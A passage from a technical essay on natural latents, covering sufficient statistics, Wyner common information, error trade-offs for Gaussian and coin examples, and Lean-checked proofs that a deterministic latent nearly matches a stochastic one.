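where f and g are vectors of fixed length and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The statistic is then the sum of g(x) over the data. For a coin g(x) = x, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the sum is the number of heads. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance g(x) = (x, x²), so two sums are enough for any amount of data. For a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with an unknown centre, nothing shorter than the full sorted list of values is sufficient.

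The theorem requires that the range of possible values not depend on the parameter. If the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest value is a sufficient statistic, although the family is not exponential. The statistic must also be smooth, because otherwise one could encode any list of numbers in the digits of a single number. Even with these conditions, the result is restrictive. According to *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020), the statistician Persi Diaconis called it a paradox, since modern statistics uses far richer families. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) finds that other definitions of the likelihood, used to limit the influence of outliers, allow a fixed number of sufficient statistics for certain power-law distributions.

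In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the theorem to data that are neither identically distributed nor independent. If the variables are independent given θ and a summary of dimension D is sufficient, all but at most D of the variables must follow the exponential form. If they form a network where each variable interacts directly with at most k others, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For a circuit of simple logic gates k is 6, so a ten-dimensional summary of a million gates would allow fewer than 360 exceptions. Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly follow the exponential form.

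That conclusion required connecting the two theorems. The extended theorem requires a small summary and a sparse network, and Wentworth hoped to show that, given the redundant information in a system, the rest would still form a sparse network. *Natural Abstractions* reports that the proof was wrong and that Wentworth had come to think there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

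Natural latents don't need this bridge, because they don't depend on the size of the summary or the form of the distribution. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns the size of S1, whereas the test checks whether S1 and S2 agree. In case D, S1 is a single number for any length of run, but the test fails at every length. Two long samples from the same Cauchy distribution have no short sufficient statistics, but the centre can be estimated precisely from either one. The centre has a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit, the same as the coin's bias.

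The change also removed the need for the observables to be far apart. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the telephone theorem applies only in an infinite limit, while useful abstractions exist at finite scales. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy. The theorem on mediators and redunds applies to any two observables, and its bound holds for errors of any size.

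Their objection about the choice of variables still applies. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a mark and within a metre of it, but their positions are otherwise independent. If the observables are the two positions, S1 and S2 are both the side, so the side is an exact natural latent with 1 bit. Physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and separation instead. The midpoint still determines the side, but the separation has the same distribution on both sides, so it provides no information about the side. The midpoint and separation are dependent, since a midpoint close to the mark rules out a large separation, but they have no exact natural latent.

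## How small the errors of an approximate natural latent can be

Cases B, C and D have no exact natural latent, because every latent for them either leaves some dependence unexplained or contains something that can't be learned from one of the observables. An identity that holds for every latent links the three stochastic errors and shows how small they can be together.

### An identity for the three errors

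The information in an exact mediator equals the mutual information of the observables plus the mediator's two redundancy errors. For a latent that isn't an exact mediator, the same relation needs one more term. The chain rule splits the information that Λ has about both observables:

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X2;Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

The last term is one of the redundancy errors. To bring in the other, expand the information that X1 and Λ together have about X2, taking X1 first on the left and Λ first on the right:

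I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X2;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

Eliminating I(X2;Λ) from the two equations gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The total redundancy error equals the information in the latent minus the mutual information, plus the mediation error. This identity follows from the chain rule alone, so it holds for any latent and any joint distribution. For example, two runs of a thousand coin flips share 3.88 bits. If the latent is the median of the first run, it has 1 bit of information and leaves 2.94 of the shared bits unexplained, so the total redundancy error is 1 − 3.88 + 2.94 = 0.06 bits.

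For latents of the same complexity, I(X1,X2;Λ), the two kinds of error don't conflict. Both fall as the sum I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) rises, because

total redundancy error = 2 I(X1,X2;Λ) − [I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)]

mediation error = I(X1;X2) + I(X1,X2;Λ) − [I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)]

An online essay, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, makes the same point about latents computed from the data, with entropy as the measure of complexity. The conflict appears only when the complexity changes. A richer latent can explain more, but usually some of what it adds cannot be recovered from one observable alone.

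### The relaxed Wyner problem

Wyner's relaxed measure, written C_W(δ), is the least complexity of any latent with a mediation error of at most δ. At δ = 0 this is C_W. By the identity, the smallest total redundancy error that such a latent can have is

R(δ) = C_W(δ) − I(X1;X2) + δ

So the best trade-off between the two kinds of error is Wyner's relaxed problem in another form. Sula and Gastpar, who studied the relaxed quantity in detail, use the identity in an appendix to prove that C_W(δ) ≥ I(X1;X2) − δ. For natural latents, this inequality means only that redundancy errors can't be negative.

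The curve R(δ) starts at R(0) = C_W − I(X1;X2), the least total redundancy error of any exact mediator. If the observables take finitely many values, the curve reaches zero at δ = I(X1;X2) − C_GK, the mediation error of the common part. In case A, both of these points are at the origin.

The trade-off curve between mediation error and redundancy error is convex. Given any two latents on it, we can toss a biased coin, independent of the data, to choose which latent to record, and record the coin's result too. Each error of the new latent is the weighted average of the two original errors, so the curve cannot rise above the straight line between the two points. Because the curve is also never negative and eventually reaches zero, tolerating more mediation error always allows a smaller redundancy error until the redundancy error is zero.

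The curve itself is hard to find, and for most distributions nobody has an explicit formula. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) notes that Λ needs at most |X1||X2| + 1 values, where |X1| and |X2| are the numbers of values X1 and X2 can take, so for small tables a computer can search for the curve. But the search can get stuck, just as the search for C_W can.

### The Gaussian pair

Gaussian variables are the exception. A 2026 series of online essays used the identity above to apply Sula and Gastpar's solution for the Gaussian case to natural latents.

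Take case C with positive correlation ρ. Let s be the correlation at which a Gaussian pair would have exactly δ bits of mutual information, so δ = −½ log₂(1 − s²). For s between 0 and ρ, Sula and Gastpar prove that

C_W(δ) = ½ log₂ [ (1+ρ)(1−s) / ((1−ρ)(1+s)) ]

The mutual information is −½ log₂[(1−ρ)(1+ρ)], and δ is −½ log₂[(1−s)(1+s)]. Substituting both into R(δ) cancels the factors 1−ρ and 1−s, which leaves

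R(δ) = log₂((1+ρ)/(1+s))

The larger of the two redundancy errors is therefore at least ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1+s)), whatever the latent.

A Gaussian latent achieves this bound on both sides at once. Let Λ be a standard normal variable and let

X1 = aΛ + bN1 and X2 = aΛ + bN2, with a² = (ρ−s)/(1−s) and b² = 1 − a²

where N1 and N2 are standard normal variables, independent of Λ, with correlation s between them. At s = 0 this is Wyner's mediator. At s = ρ, a is zero and Λ is unrelated to the data. In between, s is the correlation that remains between X1 and X2 once Λ is known.

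The sum and difference of the observables X1 and X2 are independent, with variances 2(1+ρ) and 2(1−ρ). X1 and X2 are correlated because the sum varies more than the difference. Λ has no information about the difference, so learning Λ reduces only the variance of the sum. If the two variances become equal, no correlation is left. A latent with s above zero contains less detail about the sum, so some correlation remains, but each observable alone reveals more of what the latent does contain.

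The difficult part of the theorem is proving that no other latent does better, whatever its distribution. Sula and Gastpar replace the limit on the mediation error with a penalty for exceeding it, and prove that a Gaussian distribution minimises the resulting combination of entropies. The rest is a short calculation with 2 × 2 covariance matrices. An older inequality about Gaussian variables gives a much weaker bound: at ρ = 0.8 it implies only that C_W is at least 0.921 bits, while the true value is 1.585 bits.

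The curve is steepest near exact mediation. When the remaining correlation is s, allowing slightly more mediation error reduces the total redundancy error by 1/s − 1 times the increase, and this rate is infinite at s = 0. At ρ = 0.8, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.424 bits on each side. Leaving 0.05 of the 0.737 shared bits unexplained cuts that to 0.258 bits on each side.

At the other end of the curve, where the latent explains almost none of the dependence, each redundancy error grows by only an eighth of a bit per bit of dependence explained if ρ = 0.8. If ρ is below one third, each error grows by more than one bit per bit explained, so a weakly correlated pair has hardly any useful shared latent.

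### The best balanced latent

Suppose that all three errors matter equally, and the aim is to make the largest of them as small as possible. The best latent is the one where the mediation error equals the redundancy error on each side:

−½ log₂[(1−s)(1+s)] = ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1+s))

The factors 1+s cancel, so 1 − s = 1/(1+ρ) and s = ρ/(1+ρ). Each error is then ½ log₂[(1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ)]. As ρ approaches 1, s approaches one half and the error approaches ½ log₂(4/3), about 0.21 bits.

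| Correlation ρ | Mutual information (bits) | Redundancy error per side, best exact mediator | Each error of the best balanced latent | Balanced error as a share of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.424 | 0.159 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.183 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 7% |
| 0.999999 | 9.466 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 2% |

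The balanced error rises with the correlation, but the mutual information rises much faster. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error equal to the mutual information, so it also counts as an approximate natural latent if the tolerance is at least the mutual information. For a Gaussian pair, the definition with a single tolerance for all three errors therefore picks out something interesting only when the tolerance is at least the balanced error and less than the mutual information. This range is 0.006 to 0.007 bits at ρ = 0.1 and 0.205 to 2.826 bits at ρ = 0.99.

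### Nearly identical observables

For exact mediators of a Gaussian pair, the redundancy error grows towards half a bit on each side as the two observables become more alike.

Even when X1 and X2 are almost perfectly correlated, X2 gives about half a bit of information about Wyner's Λ beyond what X1 gives, because Λ has to be as fine-grained as the noise. Λ has variance 1−ρ given X1, and (1−ρ)/(1+ρ) given both observables. At ρ = 0.999999, the variance given X1 is one millionth, and adding X2 roughly halves it. Halving the variance of a normal variable removes half a bit of uncertainty, whatever the size of the variance.

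When ρ = 1, X2 equals X1, so Λ = X1 is an exact natural latent and the redundancy error drops abruptly from half a bit to zero. The formula R(0) = C_W − I(X1;X2) doesn't apply there, because both terms are infinite. *Common Information Dimension* (2023) points out that even Wyner's relaxed version remains infinite when a correlation equals 1.

The drop is abrupt because a Gaussian variable has infinitely many digits, and any noise, however slight, scrambles some of them. It doesn't occur for variables with finitely many values. For the bit with 1% replacement noise, C_W exceeds the mutual information by 0.040 bits, so an exact mediator can have an error of only 0.020 bits on each side, and this error goes to zero as the noise does. Rounding also avoids the drop. If two instruments report readings to the nearest thousandth and their noise is far smaller than that, the rounded readings almost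 always coincide, and either one is very nearly a natural latent for the pair.

For unrounded Gaussian readings, a latent with a small redundancy error must leave part of the dependence unexplained. With ρ close to 1, a redundancy error of 0.01 bits on each side requires a mediation error of about 2.1 bits. This error hardly depends on how much information the observables share. If they share 9.5 bits, the latent can still explain 7.4 of them.

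### Several components at once

Real observations have many parts, some shared more closely than others. Images from two cameras in one room may match closely in where the furniture is but only loosely in lighting. For jointly Gaussian vectors X1 and X2, canonical correlation analysis is a standard way to separate these parts. It finds an invertible linear change of coordinates for each vector, after which the first coordinate of X1 is correlated only with the first coordinate of X2, the second only with the second, and so on. This gives independent pairs of coordinates with correlations ρ1, ρ2, ….

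Sula and Gastpar prove that for independent pairs, Gaussian or not, the best latent treats each pair separately, so the only remaining problem is how to divide the total tolerance δ among them. In the Gaussian case, a small increase in the tolerance for a pair with remaining correlation s reduces complexity by 1/s times the increase, so extra tolerance should always go where s is smallest. As δ grows from zero, the remaining correlation therefore rises equally in every pair. When it reaches a pair's original correlation, the latent no longer has any information about that pair, and the remaining correlation continues to rise equally in the others.

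In the best latent, then, every component with a correlation above some level s keeps exactly the correlation s, and the latent omits every component below that level. If k components are above it, s satisfies

s² = 1 − 2^(−2δ/k) × Π (1 − ρi²)^(−1/k)

where the product runs over the omitted components. One has to try different values of k until the resulting s falls between the weakest component that the latent describes and the strongest one it omits. The redundancy error on each side is the sum of ½ log₂((1+ρi)/(1+s)) over the components it describes.

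For example, three components with correlations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 share 1.198, 0.322 and 0.029 bits respectively, or 1.55 bits in all.

| Mediation error (bits) | Remaining correlation | Components the latent describes | Redundancy error per side (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all three | 0.93 |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.9 only | 0.12 |
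| 1.55 | 0.90 | none | 0 |

The weakest component has only 2% of the shared information, but describing it fully would add 0.13 bits to the redundancy error on each side. The balanced latent in the third row omits that component and explains 1.25 of the 1.55 bits.

As the tolerance grows, the latent describes its remaining components less precisely and loses them one at a time, weakest first. If two observers move apart and all their correlations shrink in proportion, their best shared latent would lose whole features in the same order, each at a definite distance. This follows from the Gaussian model, and whether anything similar happens to the concepts of people or trained systems is an empirical question.

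Errors also add up over components. For a hundred independent components, each with a correlation close to 1, a balanced latent has about 21 bits of each error. The shared information is also a hundred times greater, so the relative error is the same as for one component.

### Which of these results need Gaussian variables

The identity, the two ends of the curve, its convexity and the separate treatment of independent pairs hold for other distributions too. The limit of half a bit for exact mediators, the 0.21-bit balanced error and the common remaining correlation are theorems only about jointly Gaussian variables, because they come from Sula and Gastpar's formula, which does not hold for other distributions. According to *Common Information Dimension*, Gaussian variables are the only continuous ones for which even C_W has a closed form.

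Even the noisy copy in case B was an open problem in 2020, when *Common Information Components Analysis* reported a bound and a conjecture for its relaxed quantity but no solution. It is still easy to construct a latent whose three errors are all 0.129 bits, by using a biased coin to choose between Wyner's fair bit, whose redundancy errors are 0.171 bits each, and a constant, whose mediation error is 0.531 bits.

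A noisier version of Wyner's latent does better. When the two observables agree, Λ takes their common value with probability 0.945, compared with 0.997 for Wyner's latent. When they disagree, Λ is a fair coin toss in both versions. The noisier latent has 0.623 bits of information about the data instead of 0.873, and each of its three errors is about 0.09 bits, or 17% of the mutual information.

Since independent pairs add up, a million independent copies of case B leave this percentage unchanged. If the pairs are not independent, combining them can make a large difference. Sula and Gastpar give an example with a random bit Z that neither observer sees directly. Alice and Bob each see their own independent fair bit, followed by the exclusive-or of that bit with Z. Alice's first bit is independent of Bob's first bit, and her second is independent of his second, so each pair alone has no correlation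 to explain. But each observer can recover Z by combining their two bits, and Z is an exact natural latent with one full bit.

### Long runs of one coin

The coin in case D isn't Gaussian, but with long runs its bias behaves like Wyner's Gaussian latent. It is an exact mediator with a redundancy error of about half a bit, because a second run halves the variance of the estimate from the first. The exact values for equal runs of n flips, starting from a uniform prior, are:

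| Flips per run | Mutual information of the runs (bits) | Redundancy error of the bias, per side (bits) | Error as a share of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 241% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 | 6% |

Giving one observer more data than the other increases the total error. If Alice has n flips and Bob has m, with both runs long, then Bob's run adds ½ log₂(1 + m/n) bits to what Alice knows about the bias, and hers adds ½ log₂(1 + n/m) bits to what he knows. These amounts are their errors. If Bob has nine times as many flips as Alice, his error is only 0.08 bits, but hers is 1.66 bits. The total is smallest when the runs are equally long, where it is 1 bit.

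The same argument about variances extends the half-bit result for coins to smooth families of distributions. With d free parameters, long samples leave an error of about d/2 bits on each side. Unlike the Gaussian theorem, this result gives the error of one particular latent and doesn't rule out a better one.

A noisy estimate of the bias balances the three errors better. This latent is the overall share of heads in the two runs combined, plus normal noise with three times that share's sampling variance. For long runs, the share of heads in each run is nearly Gaussian around the bias, so the Gaussian calculation applies approximately with s = ½, and all three errors are about 0.21 bits. The Gaussian theorem suggests that no latent for the coin can make all three errors much smaller, but nobody has proved this for coin flips.

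The error of the bias never goes away, so the bias is not a good approximate natural latent by a fixed tolerance in bits. If the definition required every error to be below 0.1 bits, the bias would fail for a thousand flips and for a trillion, and more data would not help.

A fixed tolerance seems the wrong standard here, though. Suppose Alice's latent is the bias, Bob's is any exact mediator, and the two are independent given the runs. With the half-bit error, the stochastic version of the theorem on mediators and redunds implies that Alice's latent adds at most 0 + 2 × ½ = 1 bit to the information Bob's provides about the data. For a thousand flips per run, the bias has 4.9 bits of information about the data, so Bob's latent must contain about 80% of it. For a million it must contain 90%, and the share approaches 100% as the runs get longer. The information Bob's latent may lack concerns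 differences in the bias about as small as the sampling error, which neither run could settle alone.

Suppose instead that more data means more coins. Alice and Bob each flip every coin once, and the latent is the list of all the biases. Each coin contributes 0.08 bits of mutual information and 0.20 bits of redundancy error on each side, so the error stays at 2.4 times the shared information however many coins there are. A single coin's bias is a good latent in the long run because every additional flip is evidence about the same quantity.

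## Random latents and latents computed from the data

The best latents for the noisy copy, the Gaussian pair and the coin are all partly random even when both observables are known, while a latent computed from the data is determined by them. If a random latent nearly meets the natural latent conditions, does some function of the data nearly meet them too?

For a function of the data, the deterministic and stochastic errors are equal. Let Γ be any function of the pair (X1,X2). Then

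H(Γ|X1) = I(Γ;X2|X1) + H(Γ|X1,X2)

and the last term is zero. The question is therefore how much a latent gains by containing noise. Take the total of a latent's mediation error and its two stochastic redundancy errors. The conjecture is that there is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution, some function of the data has a total error at most C times that of any latent.

The conjecture would be easy to prove if C could depend on the distribution. When the observables have finitely many values and no exact natural latent exists, the smallest total error is above zero, so some multiple of it exceeds the error of any given function of the observables. The difficulty is finding one constant that works for every distribution, whatever the finite number of values the observables can take.

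### From exact to approximate

If all three errors are zero, the double Markov property implies that the common part W, which is a function of the data, is itself a natural latent.

The approximate version is a robust form of this property, but it can't use W, because a little noise reduces W to a constant.

The exact property holds because two values that can occur together imply the same distribution for Λ. When the errors are small but not zero, that distribution can shift slightly from one value to the next, and over a chain of values the shifts can add up to a large change. In case D, a run with 500 heads often occurs with one with 520, which often occurs with one with 540, and so on. The distribution of the bias changes a little at each step, with no natural place for a cutoff between values of a latent. A function of the data has to put cutoffs somewhere, so the two runs will sometimes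 fall on opposite sides of one.

For the coin, let Γ be the first run's share of heads, sorted into intervals. Wide intervals leave some dependence between the runs unexplained, and narrow ones make Γ hard to recover from the second run. The total error is smallest when each interval is about 3.6 times as wide as the standard deviation of the difference between the two shares. For runs of a thousand flips and a bias near one half, that width is about 8 percentage points. The mediation error is then about 0.53 bits, and the second run leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about Γ, for a total of 1.25 bits. With longer runs the intervals get narrower but the total stays the same. The noisy estimate of the bias has three errors of about 0.21 bits each, for a total of 0.62 bits, which is about half as much.

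### Why a function is worth having

Wentworth and Lorell later called the stochastic version of their paper mediocre, mainly because stochastic latents gave weaker guarantees and every result needed the same confusing caveat. If Alice's latent is stochastic, Bob's may contain almost all the information hers has about the data without determining her latent's value.

Bob can work out the value of a deterministic latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of the data usually gives the latent's value. It does, because guessing the most probable value given the data is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If the conditional entropy is 0.1 bits, the guess is wrong at most 5% of the time.

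Stochastic latents are easier to find, however. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out, one can search a dataset for three variables that each mediate between the other two. If the conjecture holds and the three errors total T bits, some function Γ has a total error of at most CT, and any exact mediator that Bob uses leaves at most CT bits of uncertainty about Γ. Alice and Bob can both look for Γ without comparing their latents, because it depends only on the distribution of the observables, on which they agree.

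### The proof of August 2025 and its flaw

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε implies a deterministic one with errors of about 2ε or 3ε. In August they announced their own two-step proof, with a bound of 9ε.

The first step, resampling, replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. Given X2, X1 then provides no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. The proof relied on a lemma that the other redundancy error grows by at most a constant factor.

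The second step takes a latent with this property, none of whose other errors can be reduced without increasing another. If two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of X2, they imply the same distribution for X1, so merging them doesn't increase any of the errors. After all such mergers, each value of X2 can occur with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. This step depends on the first, and when Wentworth and Lorell optimised latents numerically without resampling, the results often lacked this structure.

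In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe trying to improve the constant and finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples and showed that the error of the faulty step, resampling, can grow without limit.

For example, let the pair (0,0) have probability ½, the pair (0,1) a tiny probability c, and the pair (1,1) the remaining ½ − c. Let Λ be 0 when X1 is 0, and a fair coin toss when X1 is 1. X2 adds no information about Λ once X1 is known, and X1 adds only about c bits once X2 is known. After resampling from X2, the latent can be 1 even when X1 is 0, though this is very rare. X2 now does add information about the latent once X1 is known, and this redundancy error is about c(½ log₂(1/c) − 0.28) bits. That is 9.7 times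 the original error of about c bits when c is one in a million, and nearly 20 times when c is one in a trillion.

The theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper still held, because they assume deterministic redundancy. But Wentworth and Lorell no longer had an argument that this assumption excluded little of interest.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches over observables with two values each, the total error of the best function was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best noisy latent. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, but the searches often got stuck in poor solutions.

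They also tried to prove the conjecture using only three simple functions: a constant, X1 and X2. The best of these has a total error equal to the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2). No function does better for the noisy copy, but in case A each of the three has a total error of 1 bit while V has none, so these three functions aren't enough in general.

### Lorell's proof and the size of the constant

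On 11 August 2026 David Lorell published a proof that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the data has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any latent. The proof took about a month of work with language models and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

With a constant this large, the theorem has little practical use. It improves on a constant latent only when the smallest total error is less than 1/1,771 of the mutual information. In case D, that would require runs of more than 2^2000 flips.

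Other contributors, several of them also using language models, lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and then below 7, with Lean proofs. With a constant of 7, the theorem improves on a constant latent in case D once the runs have about 2,000 flips. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the total is at most 3ε, so each error of the function is at most 21ε. This is still several times the bound the bounty required.

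The best possible constant can't be much smaller than 2. The table compares the smallest total errors for four pairs of observables, using the best known noisy latent for each pair.

| Observables | Noisy latent (bits) | Function of the data (bits) | The function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tosses from the box | 0.268 | 0.320 | a constant | 1.19 |
| Case B | 0.269 | 0.469 | X1 | 1.75 |
| Noisy copy with 11% errors | 0.275 | 0.500 | X1 | 1.82 |
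| Case D, long runs | 0.62 | 1.25 | share of heads, in intervals | 2.0 |

For the three noisy copies, the functions listed are the best possible. The coin may have a better function than the one in the table, so its ratio is not a lower bound on C. Searches over larger probability tables raised the proven lower bound to about 1.95, and a computer calculation for an explicit distribution on 30 points around a circle then showed that C is greater than 2. A Lean proof shows that a factor of 2 is enough when each observable has two values, so noise can help more when the observables have more values. The best constant for two observables therefore lies between 2 and 7. Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number.

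### Holding the mediation error fixed

The theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, so the function may have a larger mediation error than the noisy latent, offset by smaller redundancy errors. A stronger theorem would require the function to have no more mediation error than the latent, and then bound its redundancy errors. Case B shows that no such theorem holds with a universal constant.

Let the latent V equal X1 with a small probability λ, decided by an independent coin flip, and otherwise be blank. V accounts for a fraction λ of the dependence between X1 and X2, so its mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.531 bits. V gives λ × 0.469 bits about X1 once X2 is known, and nothing about X2 once X1 is known, so its total redundancy error is 0.469λ bits.

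A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than V's, so it doesn't qualify. Any other function splits the four possible pairs into at least two groups. The pairs form a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, in which neighbours share the value of one observable. Splitting the ring into groups breaks at least two links. Each broken link adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy error, because the shared value doesn't determine which group the pair is in. So every non-constant function has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, and X1 achieves this minimum. That is 1/λ times the redundancy error of V, a ratio that grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

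A noisy latent can mix options, which a function of the data can't do. By tossing a biased coin to choose between X1 and a constant, V can reach any point on the straight line between their errors. The four pairs can be grouped in only 15 ways, so functions reach at most 15 points, and none of these has a mediation error just below the constant's.

Mixing doesn't affect the theorem about totals in the same way. A mixture of X1 and a constant has a total error between 0.469 and 0.531 bits, which is never lower than that of X1 alone. Noise reduces the total only when it blurs the latent's values, as in the noisy version of Wyner's bit, rather than switching the latent between two functions.

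The counterexample also no longer works if the function may have slightly more mediation error than V. If it may have 0.05 bits more, the constant function qualifies whenever λ is below about 0.09, and the ratio for this family never exceeds 11. If it may have twice V's mediation error, the ratio never exceeds 2. Weaker versions of the stronger theorem may therefore still be true.

### Long records of independent pairs

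When there are many independent pairs, a function of the data can imitate random mixing. Given 100 independent copies of case B, a function can record X1 from the first pair and ignore the other 99. Its errors exactly equal those of a latent that reveals each pair's X1 with probability 1%.

For long records of independent pairs, a latent computed from the data can match the per-pair errors of any noisy latent M as closely as desired. This follows from Gray and Wyner's coding network, where the sender computes a common message from the two records and sends it to both receivers. The number of bits each receiver gets beyond the minimum needed to recover its record is, per pair, one of M's redundancy errors. Once that record is known, the common message has at most about that much uncertainty left per pair. A similar counting argument bounds the mediation error.

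The constant in Lorell's theorem therefore measures the advantage of noise for a single draw of the observables. Longer runs of one coin don't remove this advantage in the same way, because they are not independent pairs.

### A proof without a readable argument

Lorell said the proof was not fit for readers and published no prose version of it. The Lean check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that code written by AI needs further tests before a reader can rely on it. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had independently formalized the conjecture by hand. That researcher then connected Lorell's proof to this version with a small amount of extra code and ran a stricter checker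 designed to catch proofs that exploit loopholes.

The first proof for any number of observables established a different statement from the one its author intended. It used a weaker form of redundancy, in which all the observables but one determine the latent, while in the intended form any single observable does. The author noticed this only after announcing the result, and then added the intended version.

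The checked proof shows that noise can help by at most a constant factor, but it doesn't give a practical way to find the function that computes the latent from the data. Trying every function is feasible for small tables, since there are 15 for a 2 × 2 table and 21,147 for a 3 × 3 table, but a 4 × 4 table has more than ten billion. Lorell hoped for a constructive proof, which would show how to find the function.

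The size of the constant is a rough guide to how much a proof explains. If the true value is near 2, a proof that gives 1,771 must use very loose inequalities, so its steps probably don't reflect why noise helps so little. Proving a nearly tight bound would require identifying the distributions where noise helps most and accounting for them. The proof of 698 relied partly on maximal correlation, the quantity that limits how well two observers can agree on a bit, and this may be a clue to why noise helps so little. The proof of a constant below 7 combines several people's work and has a written outline.

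Language models can also be trained to simplify formal proofs. The models in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) shortened machine-written Lean proofs by an average of 63% on one benchmark and 26% on a harder one. Shorter proofs are easier to study, but the training rewards only brevity and correctness, so a shortened proof may not reveal the idea that makes the theorem true.

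## Three or more observables

Most of the results so far concern two observables, but a gas has many chunks and a die can have any number of rolls. The definitions extend directly. A latent Λ is a mediator if all of X1, ..., Xn are independent given Λ, and a redund if each of them alone determines it. The mediation error becomes

Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ)

This is the number of extra bits an observer who already knows Λ needs to store the observables separately instead of together. With two observables, it equals I(X1;X2|Λ).

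Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem on mediators and redunds for any number n of observables. The bound H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ δ + 2ε doesn't grow with n, because the proof uses only two of the observables, and the dependence between any two is at most the dependence among all of them.

### Adding an observable

The common part of n observables is the most informative variable that each of them determines. Any variable that X1, X2 and X3 each determine is also a redund for X1 and X2, so it is a function of the common part of X1 and X2. Adding an observable can therefore lower C_GK but can't raise it.

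Wyner common information, by contrast, cannot decrease when a third observable is added. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (Liu, Xu and Chen, 2010) defines it as the least information an exact mediator can carry about all the observables. If X1, X2 and X3 are independent given M, so are X1 and X2, and M has at least as much information about all three as about those two. The minimum for three observables is therefore at least the minimum for two.

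In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, each pair of observables shares a private variable and nothing else connects the three. If the private variables are fair bits, C_GK and C_W are both 1 bit for any two observables. For all three together, C_GK is zero, because no bit is present in all of them, and C_W is 3 bits, because a full explanation has to include every private bit. The paper also extends Wyner's result about separate generators. Two machines printing two of these observables need one shared random bit per round, but three machines printing all three from the same shared string need three bits per round. Liu and colleagues suggest that "common information" may no longer be a suitable name.

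The quantity can have a finite limit. For the coin drawn from the box, Liu and colleagues' formula gives 0.742 bits for two tosses, 0.862 for three, 0.957 for five and 0.997 for ten. The limit is 1 bit, the entropy of the coin's identity, because enough tosses reveal which coin it was. C_GK is zero throughout.

As with two observables, an exact natural latent exists if and only if C_GK equals C_W. Since the gap between them can only widen, adding an observable can destroy an exact natural latent but can't create one. In the example with private bits, every pair has a natural latent and the triple has none. (Mutual information has no fixed direction. One common extension to three variables, I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|X3), is −1 bit in case E.)

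### Strong and weak redundancy

Strong redundancy requires that each observable alone determine the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that every set of n − 1 observables determine it. The two conditions are the same when n is 2, and for larger n the strong one implies the weak one. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 essay uses the weak condition, and their 2025 paper uses the strong one.

Their example of dogs illustrates the difference. Dogs usually have four legs, but a particular dog may have three, so a single dog doesn't determine the general properties of dogs. Leaving one dog out of a large sample, though, hardly changes the properties estimated from it.

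Weak redundancy also follows from a requirement of translatability. Any n − 1 observables form an exact mediator, because given them only one variable is left, and it has no others to depend on. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* uses this fact to show that a latent determined by every mediator must be weakly redundant.

For exact redunds the converse is also true. Let R be a weak redund and M any exact mediator. For a fixed value of M, the observables are independent, so any combination of their possible values can occur. Changing a single observable can't change R, because the other n − 1 determine it. Changing one observable at a time can turn any possible outcome into any other, so R is constant for each value of M.

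Therefore, if Bob's latent explains the dependence among all n observables, Alice can be certain that it determines hers if and only if hers is a weak redund. If his latent explains only the dependence between X1 and X2, she can be certain only if hers is a redund for those two.

### Three bits, two of them independent

In case E, X3 is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, and any two of the three bits are independent. No non-constant variable can therefore be a function of each of two different observables separately, so the only strong redund is a constant. A constant has a mediation error of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, so case E has no exact strong natural latent.

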